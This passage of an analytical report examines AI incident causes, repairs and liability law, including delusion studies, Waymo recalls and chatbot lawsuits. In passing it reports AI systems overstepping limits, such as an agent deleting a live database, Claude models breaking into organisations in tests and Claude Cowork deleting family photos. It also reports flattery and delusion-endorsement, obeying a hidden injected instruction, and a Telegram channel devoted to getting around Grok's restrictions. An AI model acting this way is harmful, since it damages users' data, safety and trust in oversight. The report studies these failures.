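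Despite the attachment, the relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect, good or bad, on emotional or social health. The trial also tested the third step of the loop by giving some versions access to earlier conversations. This memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes, though it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. The result casts some doubt on the importance of memory, but short daily chats with a cross-section of adults are very different from the months-long conversations in the logs.

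In a third experiment, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though 29% of participants had dropped out by then. Broader wellbeing did not improve.

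Most of these people used ChatGPT for work or information, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. This harm could occur even if every reply were accurate and appropriate, because it comes from lost conversations with other people. The evidence is modest, since participants knew which group they were in and all of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

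*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), however, describes other experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for up to a week, about as well as talking to a human stranger. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because talking to a chatbot can be better than spending an evening alone but worse than talking to the colleague it replaces.

### Changing one part at a time

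Some 2026 experiments come closer to a counterfactual test. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had newer models reply to the same messages in 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 harmed users, and measured how often the replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious.

| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original conversations, mostly with GPT-4o | 86.2% |
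| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |

The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the same messages must come largely from the models. The fall from 86.2% to 50.3% is harder to explain, because GPT-4o also wrote most of the original replies. The researchers had selected harmful passages, so a rerun would probably look better by chance alone. The rerun also lacked ChatGPT's memory and original system prompt, both of which may have made the original conversations worse.

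In the same study, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the user's conversation. The user's latest message was the same in both conditions, so a test without the long history would have underestimated the danger. But the experiment scored single replies to fixed transcripts, and no user answered the new models, so it could not test whether better replies would have left anyone less convinced.

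*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which most researchers use. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, another language model played a user drawn to conspiracies or delusions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

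Wang and colleagues argued that the same model can fail differently in different configurations, but their study of agents lacked this comparison. The test is imperfect because only OpenAI knows whether the underlying models were identical. GPT-5's behaviour through the programming interface had reversed between August and October 2025 without a change of name. Each condition also had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders often disagreed about individual replies.

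In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the simulated user to help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined as the user's delusion deepened, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. Scoring replies separately and counting the referrals would miss this difference and rate the two models as equally safe.

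### Grok's public replies

On X, users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to edit it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind nonconsensual AI-made intimate images, cites a May 2025 report by 404 Media on Grok publicly undressing women in photos on X. The problem was therefore public more than seven months before the wave of January 2026.

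The model, the users and the platform each contributed something different. The model could produce a sexualized picture of a real person. A tester could discover this with one request and no audience, so it is an ordinary defect. The users asked for the pictures, which is misuse. Some went to considerable trouble to get them. 404 Media also reported in January 2026 on a Telegram channel devoted to getting around Grok's restrictions. People like these would probably have made such images without X's public threads.

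X supplied the audience by placing the picture beneath the woman's post, where her followers could see it, whereas students in the Almendralejo case had to share the fake images themselves. Everyone else who read the thread on X could also see that such requests worked.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people ask Grok for an image on their own initiative, and that each image posted in public inspires 0.9 further requests on average. If Grok fulfils every request, it produces 100 / (1 − 0.9), or 1,000 images. If it refuses half, it produces 50 initial images, each of which leads to 0.45 more, for a total of 50 / (1 − 0.45), or about 91.

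| | Grok posts the image publicly | Grok sends it only to the requester |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok fulfils every request** | 1,000 images | 100 images |
| **Grok refuses half of requests** | 91 images | 50 images |

Refusing half of the requests prevents half of the images in private but 91% of them in public, where each refusal also prevents imitations. Testing the model alone would show how often it complies, but not that publicity could multiply the number of images by ten.

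In this example, the interaction explains the scale of the harm but not its existence, because a single fake nude harms the woman it depicts even if nobody imitates it. To measure how much X's design added to the harm in the real episode, investigators would need X's records of requests, refusals, public posts and views. They would also need to know how many people made a request after seeing somebody else's result.

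### Do these cases reduce to ordinary defects?

A sceptic could say that calling these harms interaction effects makes simple faults sound mysterious. A model that did not flatter people would break the loop at its second step, and a model that refused to undress real people would have stopped most of the edits on X. Good evidence supports this view. The flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update came from training, and GPT-5.4 behaves far better than GPT-4o on the same transcripts. Mehta and colleagues found that the strongest influence was the chatbot's influence on itself. Developers can test whether a model keeps repeating its own earlier mistakes and try to train that tendency away.

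Many of the warning signs are also visible in single replies. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight behaviours, such as claiming emotions or promising to agree with the user unconditionally. Their best detector examined one reply at a time. On average, 86% of its alarms were correct and it found 76% of the cases.

Yet the same researchers do not treat an alarm as proof of harm. They argue that one affectionate reply may be harmless while repeated or escalating affection may not be, depending partly on the user's circumstances, which the detector cannot observe. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) similarly argues that, in psychosis, each reply may appear benign although the whole conversation shows that the user is deteriorating. Reviewing messages one at a time can therefore miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

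Much of the evidence offered for accumulation shows only that testing a chatbot's first reply is not enough. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of harmful chatbot behaviour, includes 229 real conversations in which the first reply was acceptable and a later one broke a rule. A reviewer who checked every message would have found the bad reply, so these conversations do not show that harm can occur without one. The same is true of the logs in which chatbots encouraged self-harm.

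The loneliness experiment is better evidence for the stronger claim, because flattery is unlikely to explain the effect on people who mostly asked ChatGPT about work. The timing of GPT-4o's referrals is also a property of the whole conversation. But the loneliness effect was small, and the referral finding came from a simulated user. Nobody has yet shown that a conversation made up entirely of acceptable replies caused severe delusions or suicide.

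Another problem with the objection is that a successful repair doesn't prove where the cause was. As with the Mars lander, changing one part can end a failure that arose from the interaction between parts. A less flattering model might therefore end most delusional spirals even if they arise from the exchange between model and user.

The two explanations make different predictions about users whose chatbots gave only acceptable replies. If bad replies are the whole cause, these users should be no worse off after long conversations than after short ones. If harm accumulates, they should be worse off after long ones. Comparing existing users would not settle this, because troubled people may talk for longer, a problem the OpenAI and MIT trial also had.

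A company could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning consenting users to four groups. One would get a less flattering model, another would get limits on memory and conversation length, a third would get both, and the last would keep the existing product. The defect explanation would gain support if the new model alone prevented as much harm as both changes together. Accumulation would gain support if the limits prevented further harm even where reviewers had approved every reply. No group would get a more dangerous chatbot than the one its members already used, but the trial would have to be very large because severe harm is rare.

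## Which repairs work for which causes?

Making a model less flattering might prevent a delusional spiral, and so might limiting conversation length, which leaves the model unchanged. Many incidents similarly have more than one possible repair. When harm depends on several conditions at once, removing any one of them prevents it, so a repair can change a different part of the system from the one that caused the problem. For example, Replit's separation of development databases from live ones protects the data even if the agent keeps ignoring instructions.

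Whether a repair works depends largely on how many ways the cause can lead to the harm. An agent can delete a live database only if it has access, so removing that access prevents the deletion whatever the agent's reason. A chatbot can repeat a false accusation in countless wordings, so a filter that recognises some of them will miss others. Retraining can address all the wordings at once, but it usually makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it.

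| Repair | Causes it can reach | Typical speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Habits in the weights, such as flattery or invention | Weeks or months | Computing, and possible side effects on other behaviour |
| Rollback | Anything that arrived with the latest version | Hours to a day | The update's improvements, and clues to the cause |
| Prompt or filter change | Behaviour that an instruction can steer or a filter can recognise | Hours | Good answers blocked, reworded bad ones missed |
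| Software fix | Faults in or between programs, once engineers understand them | Days or weeks | Engineers' time, and the risk of new bugs |
| Permission limit | Damage an agent does through its tools | Same day | Slower work and more approvals |
| Product limit | Harm that needs a long conversation, an audience or a particular setting | Same day | Useful features |
| User warning | Mistakes by people who would act differently if they knew the risk | Same day | Little money, but many people ignore it |
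| Staff training | Mistakes by reviewers and operators | Weeks | Repeated courses, because attention fades |
| Withdrawal | Every cause inside the product | Same day | Everything the product was good for |

The speeds are rough guides from individual cases, and there are fewer good measurements of how well the repairs work. Further training reduced biased reasoning in a copy of Mythos 5, but most Claude Code users did not change their effort setting in response to Anthropic's notices. Wang and colleagues also found agent failures that an approval step would miss.

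### What organisations do after an incident

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of responses to AI incidents. The researchers gathered 9,705 news articles about incidents and used a language model to extract the responses each one reported. They found at least one action in 6,893 articles (71%). The model then sorted these actions into 32 types, assigning up to five per article, for a total of 23,994 labels.

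Of the 32 types, 23 came from an existing MIT list based on published frameworks for managing AI risk. The researchers added the other nine, which include withdrawing a feature, suspending use in one country, lawsuits, compensation and denying responsibility. These nine account for 9,629 labels, or 40% of the total, so the frameworks had left out much of what organisations, courts and regulators do. The paper describes the addition as a 67% increase in coverage, which is the number of new labels divided by the 14,365 labels for the original types, but the number of types grew by 39%.

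The study records what journalists reported. Despite its title, it does not measure what works, because the researchers did not check whether the harm stopped. They count a flat denial as a response, and in an example about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the extracted actions include an apology alongside the removal of more than 50 channels. The study also counts articles rather than incidents, so an incident that many outlets covered can count many times.

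Such a count does not show whether a less drastic repair would have done nearly as well. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up, which cost the airline US$482 plus legal expenses, and it then suspended the chatbot entirely. The suspension certainly stopped the chatbot from inventing policies, but making it quote the airline's published rules might have prevented most of these errors.

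### Containing a fault on purpose

Researchers can test how well a repair works by deliberately causing a failure and comparing what happens with and without the repair. *Compound AI System Reliability*, the study of 150 incidents, did this on a test product with six components, including a document search, a language model and a set of tools. It introduced 23 faults, one for each type of failure it had identified, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each repair.

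| Repair | Measured effect | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Failure reaches 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 (89% fewer) | Under 2 milliseconds per request |
| Output checks | Catch 73% of silent failures | About 120 milliseconds |
| Separate resources for each component | Failure affects 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% | 18% more memory at peak |
| Strict data formats between components | 92% fewer integration failures | 5 to 15 milliseconds per handover |

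A software circuit breaker doesn't repair a failing service, but it keeps the failure from disabling the rest of the system. Suppose a shop's chatbot relies on an outside service for delivery dates, and the service stops responding. Each request waits until it times out, the waiting requests fill the memory, and soon customers asking only for the price of a lamp get no answer either. After five failures within 30 seconds, the breaker stops sending requests to the service for the next 30 seconds and immediately returns a prepared reply, such as a note that delivery dates are unavailable.

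Wrong answers usually trigger no error code, so the researchers recommend that the breaker also track quality measures, such as how relevant the retrieved documents are.

The first of the two output checks measures the average similarity between a question and the documents the search has found, and raises an alarm if it falls below 0.62. A threshold like this could have exposed the mismatched search index on the first day, because average similarity had fallen to 0.41. The second check compares the finished answer with the retrieved documents. It would probably have passed the answers in that case, because they could match the retrieved documents even though those were the wrong documents.

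These results come from one system under controlled conditions. The researchers took the faults from their own list of failure types, so the tests provide little evidence about faults they hadn't anticipated. They also warn that products with 20 or more components, or with people in the loop, can fail in other ways. With at least three repairs combined, the average recovery time was 8.4 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes with monitoring alone. The improvement would be smaller for the many companies that already retry failed requests automatically.

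The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, and an output check can block more good answers than wrong ones. Suppose a product gives 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong. A check that catches 73% of the wrong answers blocks 730. If it also rejects 2% of the good answers, it blocks another 1,980. The researchers suggest that where speed matters, companies let such checks log problems in the background and use blocking checks only for high-stakes answers.

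### An accusation that came back

In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot presented Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, and supplied his address and telephone number. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* gives Bernklau's explanation that the system had confused him with the people in his decades of articles about abuse and fraud. The accusations disappeared after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that they returned a few days later.

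Microsoft probably suppressed particular answers or search results without changing how Copilot connected a byline to a crime, so a reworded question or a refreshed search could bring the accusation back. The temporary improvement may also have been partly luck, since a chatbot's answers vary.

Correcting the model itself is no easier. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) describes a complaint by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a false date of birth for him. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied that this was impossible. A language model doesn't store facts about a person in a separate record that an engineer can edit. The company could block every answer about that person, but this would also suppress true statements.

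Microsoft had more success in 2023 when it limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot. That February, as Wang and colleagues recount, a journalist spent two hours trying to get the chatbot back to ordinary search while it declared its love for him. Microsoft blamed very long sessions for confusing the model and capped each conversation at five exchanges. The cap did not improve the model, which could still have produced something strange in its third reply, but it ended conversations before they could develop as the journalist's had.

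Microsoft's cap on conversation length would not have helped Bernklau, because the accusation against him appeared in a single reply. The cap also cut off people with long but harmless questions, and Microsoft began to relax it within days.

### Waymo's school buses

Waymo's recall over school buses is a harder case because violations continued after the company identified and repaired a specific cause. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the fault. Waymo's cars had long-standing features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new software version changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus would then sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

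The features began causing this behaviour only when the new prediction method arrived, so this was an interaction between two pieces of software. Waymo made a local repair, changing the order of priorities so that staying put for a school bus came before getting out of the way. It decided on the fix on 30 October and had installed it in every affected car by 17 November. By then it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo thought its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, and that it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

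The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, some of them after the update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the best documented one, which took place on 12 January. The car correctly stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car then drove past the extended stop arms while children were boarding.

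The November fix may have worked that morning, since the car stopped and stayed where it was until a person answering remotely gave it the wrong answer, which led to the same violation. Better training for the people who give these answers might make such mistakes rarer. A rule that no remote answer can override a stop arm the car detects would probably be more dependable, though it could strand a car that mistakes another object for a stop arm.

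Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus. Austin has reported thousands of such violations in one school year, and officials quoted by School Bus Fleet attribute the vast majority to human drivers. These counts are relevant to Waymo's claim to drive better than humans, but testing the claim would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met. Waymo also gives no rate for the "material improvement" it reports in The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. Its report of no citations since March 2026 is more encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time. Claims Journal reports that the regulator's review is also meant to establish what caused the incidents after the update.

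### Keeping the car off the road

Waymo has also tried limiting where and when its cars drive. On 20 April 2026 an empty car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo reacted the same day by restricting driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent remedy.

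A month later, another empty car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. The recall report describes the earlier repair as limits on when and where the cars could operate, though The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* calls it a software patch that failed. Those limits depended partly on official weather alerts, and the street flooded before the National Weather Service had issued one. With San Antonio already offline, Waymo then paused service in four more cities, which is a much blunter limit but does not depend on a forecast.

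Waymo's cars had more incidents in closed freeway lanes after a software update meant to fix the problem. In April and May 2026, they drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, in some cases between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California barred the driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide.

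These counts show that the June update did not end such incidents, but not whether it made them rarer. Staying off freeways will end them, because a car has to be on a freeway to enter a closed freeway lane. But it also makes trips slower for every passenger, including the great majority who would never have encountered a construction crew.

### Three repairs for an invented precedent

Invented legal citations allow a direct comparison of repairs, because the developer, the maker of the legal software and the law firm can each address the problem. In a hypothetical example, lawyers use a chatbot for 10,000 court filings, 500 drafts contain an invented case, and the lawyers miss the invented case in 20% of those drafts. As a result, 100 filings with invented cases reach a judge.

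| Repair | Assumed effect | False filings that reach a court |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 |
| Model: retraining | Halves the number of invented cases | 50 |
| Product: automatic search of a legal database | Catches 90% of invented cases | 10 |
| Institution: a colleague opens every cited case | Cuts the share overlooked from 20% to 5% | 25 |
| All three | | About 1 |

The database search works best here because software can check whether a precedent appears in the records far more reliably than it can judge whether a legal argument is sound. For example, Popchanovska and colleagues report that one California firm's brief cited two authorities that nobody could find in any legal database. A search would have flagged them. But the search protects only people who use that product. Retraining also helps someone who asks the same model about a tenancy dispute at home, and the firm's rule works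 with any chatbot, including one that a junior lawyer uses without permission.

Courts have also imposed penalties. In 2023 two lawyers had to pay a total of $5,000 over six invented citations. A court later fined a Texas lawyer $2,000 and ordered the lawyer to take a course on generative AI, and the California firm had to pay $31,000 in 2025. Lawyers kept submitting invented citations for at least two years after the first fine, so fines have not ended the practice. They may still have slowed it, because far more lawyers were using chatbots by then.

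The repairs can also interfere with one another. A petition in Utah contained invented quotations as well as invented cases. A search that only confirms that a case exists will miss a false quotation attributed to a real case. Suppose another 100 of the 10,000 drafts contain such a quotation. If lawyers overlook 20% of the faulty drafts, 120 false filings reach a court before any repair, and the database search should reduce that to 30. But if the lawyers come to trust the search and overlook 60% of the faulty drafts that remain, the total is 90, and filings with false quotations rise from 20 to 60. The software maker could reduce that risk by showing the original passage beside each quotation, so that checking it takes a few seconds.

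## Who is held accountable for each kind of cause?

A lawyer who files an invented quotation is accountable to the court for it, even if better software would have caught the mistake. Holding someone accountable is usually harder for people harmed by an AI incident, who have to find someone to sue and show that what happened fits a recognised legal claim. These claims are older than AI and were not designed for interaction effects, though several can cover them.

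### From a cause to a claim

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many courts use the definitions of three kinds of defect in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Claimants can also sue for negligence, which concerns conduct rather than the product. In either case, they must also prove that the defect or carelessness caused them harm.

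| Claim | What the claimant must show | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The product departed from its intended design, however careful the maker was | A compiler bug makes a sound model choose poor words |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product was not reasonably safe without it | A companion chatbot has no age check |
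| Failure to warn | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk | A manual omits that cruise control ignores stationary cars at high speed |
| Negligence | Someone owed a duty of care and did not take reasonable care | A company films its test drivers but seldom checks the recordings |

Some states judge designs differently, by whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

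A language model's errors can be hard to classify as manufacturing defects or design defects. If a model invents a legal precedent, the fact that every user gets the same weights suggests a design defect. But no developer designs a model to invent precedents, so a claimant could argue that each one is a departure from the design, like a crack in a bottle. The classification matters because someone who alleges a design defect often has to show that a better design was available. GPT-5.4 behaved far better than GPT-4o on the same messages from harmed users, but that helps a claimant only if OpenAI could have built something similar at the time of the harm.

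Judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

In the hospital example, restoring the pharmacist's attention prevented 500 harmful errors in every 100,000 drafts. Suppose the hospital produces 100,000 drafts a year, each harmful error costs $2,000, and planting known errors in the pharmacist's queue costs $50,000 a year. The hospital would be careless not to plant them, because doing so would prevent $1 million of harm a year.

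The developer's position is less clear, since one party's negligence can depend on what the others did. Halving the model's errors would prevent 300 cases at this hospital, worth $600,000. If the retraining costs $5 million a year, a developer with one such customer could reasonably decline. With 20 such hospitals, the benefit rises to $12 million, and declining looks careless. But if all 20 have already restored their pharmacists' attention, retraining would prevent only 50 cases at each, worth $2 million across all of them, and the developer could again reasonably decline.

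### Several causes and "user error"

Courts usually start with a version of the counterfactual test. Several parties can meet this test at once, so incidents with two necessary causes are not unusual in law. Courts then limit liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky. Lawyers call this limit "proximate cause", although a proximate cause need not be the one closest to the harm.

Plaintiffs harmed by an interaction effect therefore tend to claim that somebody omitted a safeguard against a foreseeable interaction. The vendor of the weapons detector near Baltimore could say that the school should have confirmed the alarm. The school could reply that the detector should have recognised a bag of chips. A court could hold both responsible, since each could have expected the other to make mistakes. If nobody could have foreseen the interaction, claims for negligence and defective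 design will usually both fail, leaving the victim to bear the loss.

How the law divides a loss matters most when one party cannot pay. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to a bankrupt start-up and 30% to a solvent software company. If each pays only its own share, the victim may receive only $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the software company, which then has to seek the start-up's share from the start-up.

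Companies often blame the user, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage. In US product cases, this defence works best when nobody could have expected the use, because makers have to allow for foreseeable misuse. A carmaker, for example, should expect some drivers to glance at their phones. The driver's carelessness may still reduce the compensation, and in some states a person who bears more than half the fault receives nothing.

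### The EU's new directive

The European Union has a broader rule. Its revised Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage from defective products, even when the manufacturer took every care. The directive took effect on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass matching national laws (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The rules cover only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament summary, *Liability for defective products*).

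On 5 December 2026, the new rules did not yet apply to any product. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, although an update that substantially modifies a product can make it count as a new one. Some countries will be late in passing laws to implement the new rules. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. People generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has passed its own law.

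The full text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), counts software as a product whether people install it or use it online, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several of the factors that courts must consider fit AI closely:

- **Learning.** Courts consider any ability to learn or acquire features after sale. A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".
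- **Connections.** Courts consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This covers many interactions between programs or devices.
- **Foreseeable use.** This includes reasonable forms of misuse, such as lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and in some situations the court must presume part of the case.

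| What the court has before it | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The causal link |
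| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Whichever is likely and too difficult to prove |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for AI, because claimants can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works. They might therefore succeed in a case like EchoLeak, where outsiders could not tell why the model had obeyed a hidden instruction, if the flaw had caused damage that the directive covers.

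If a patient receives a tenfold overdose because of a wrong draft and an inattentive pharmacist, the manufacturer of the drafting software owes full compensation if the software is defective. The pharmacist's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can do so. A driver who ignores the road may therefore receive less compensation after a crash than a pedestrian hit by the same car.

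Under the directive, a company that builds a defective model into its product is liable along with the model's developer, and the victim can claim the whole sum from either. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the product's design or from the product maker's instructions. The product maker has no such defence, so in practice it will often pay first.

### What the directive leaves out

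Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or the loss of data that they do not use for work. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a delusional spiral could qualify. A lost refund, Replit's deletion of a company's database and Copilot's false accusations against Martin Bernklau would not. Claude Cowork's deletion of family photographs could qualify if it cost the owner money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell agents under their own brand are likewise liable without fault for injuries but not for money that an agent loses.

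A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence, set out in the directive's binding articles, could protect the maker of a system that fails through a new kind of interaction, despite the statement in the preamble that makers should remain liable for unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to reconcile the two. Member states may also remove the defence for specific types of product.

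The directive would probably not have helped the organisations that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests. It protects only natural persons, and it exempts a manufacturer that has neither marketed the product nor put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes growing debate over who is responsible for harm during testing.

The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier in AI cases, but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But that Act mainly sets duties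 for companies and gives victims no general right to compensation, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things.

### Four cases

Four disputes show how the parties turn causes into legal arguments.

| Case | Cause alleged by the claimants | Defendant's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The airline's chatbot gave false information | The chatbot was responsible for itself, and the right policy was on the website | The airline had to pay C$812 |
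| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The app's design was dangerous for a child | The output was protected speech, and the app was not a product | Settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT's design fostered dependence and its safeguards failed | The user misused the product | No finding of liability |
| Eight states against OpenAI | OpenAI presented an unsafe product as safe | It has built strong protections for young users | No ruling by late October 2026 |

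Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for bereaved travellers in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim the discount after booking. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal decided liability without learning whether the cause was a model, an outdated page or the software between them.

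In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's parent company, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project wrote in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the central question was whether the language model behind the chatbots was a defective product that foreseeably harmed young people. According to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the company argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote. Its fallback argument was that product liability did not apply, because the app was a service.

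Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She accepted that the app was a product where the claims concerned alleged defects, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, rather than ideas expressed in conversations. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

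This reasoning treats a harmful interaction as an ordinary design claim by identifying a feature that allegedly made it possible. It works well for a missing age check, but a model's tendency to flatter people is harder to classify because it comes from training but appears only as words. The legal scholar Eric Goldman doubts that early rulings of this kind predict much, and warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that they may give claimants false hope about how such lawsuits will end.

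The ruling took the facts in Garcia's complaint as true, and no court later tested them. Moen reports that the parties agreed on a settlement in principle in January 2026 and that the plaintiffs permanently dropped the case on 15 October. The settlement terms are not in the court record. The company had filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October, and its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announces a sale of substantially all its assets.

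In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, allege defective design and negligence. They say GPT-4o encouraged him to depend on it, that OpenAI rushed its safety testing, and that the company's systems flagged many of his messages for self-harm but did not stop the conversations. The flattering update described earlier cannot be the cause, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after he died.

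In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI blamed misuse and "unforeseeable use". It said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that the company's terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. The arguments about misuse and the terms would face obstacles under the EU directive, which counts the foreseeable behaviour of children as part of normal use and prevents companies from limiting their liability by contract. The argument that he was already at risk concerns whether ChatGPT made any difference, which would matter under either system.

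The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 rely mainly on consumer-protection law. Their central allegation is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

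A state can often win a consumer-protection claim by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused any particular death. A victory would therefore show less about why people were harmed than a verdict for the Raines would. According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by late October 2026. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for replacing such companies' voluntary commitments with a legal duty of care.

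### What companies must report

Lawsuits come after the harm and may end without any findings. Reporting duties are meant to inform governments sooner, but they differ in how much they require companies to explain.

| Duty | Who must report | Deadline | Information about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | An investigation after the report |
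| EU general-purpose AI code | Signatories with the most advanced models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The chain of events and a root-cause analysis |
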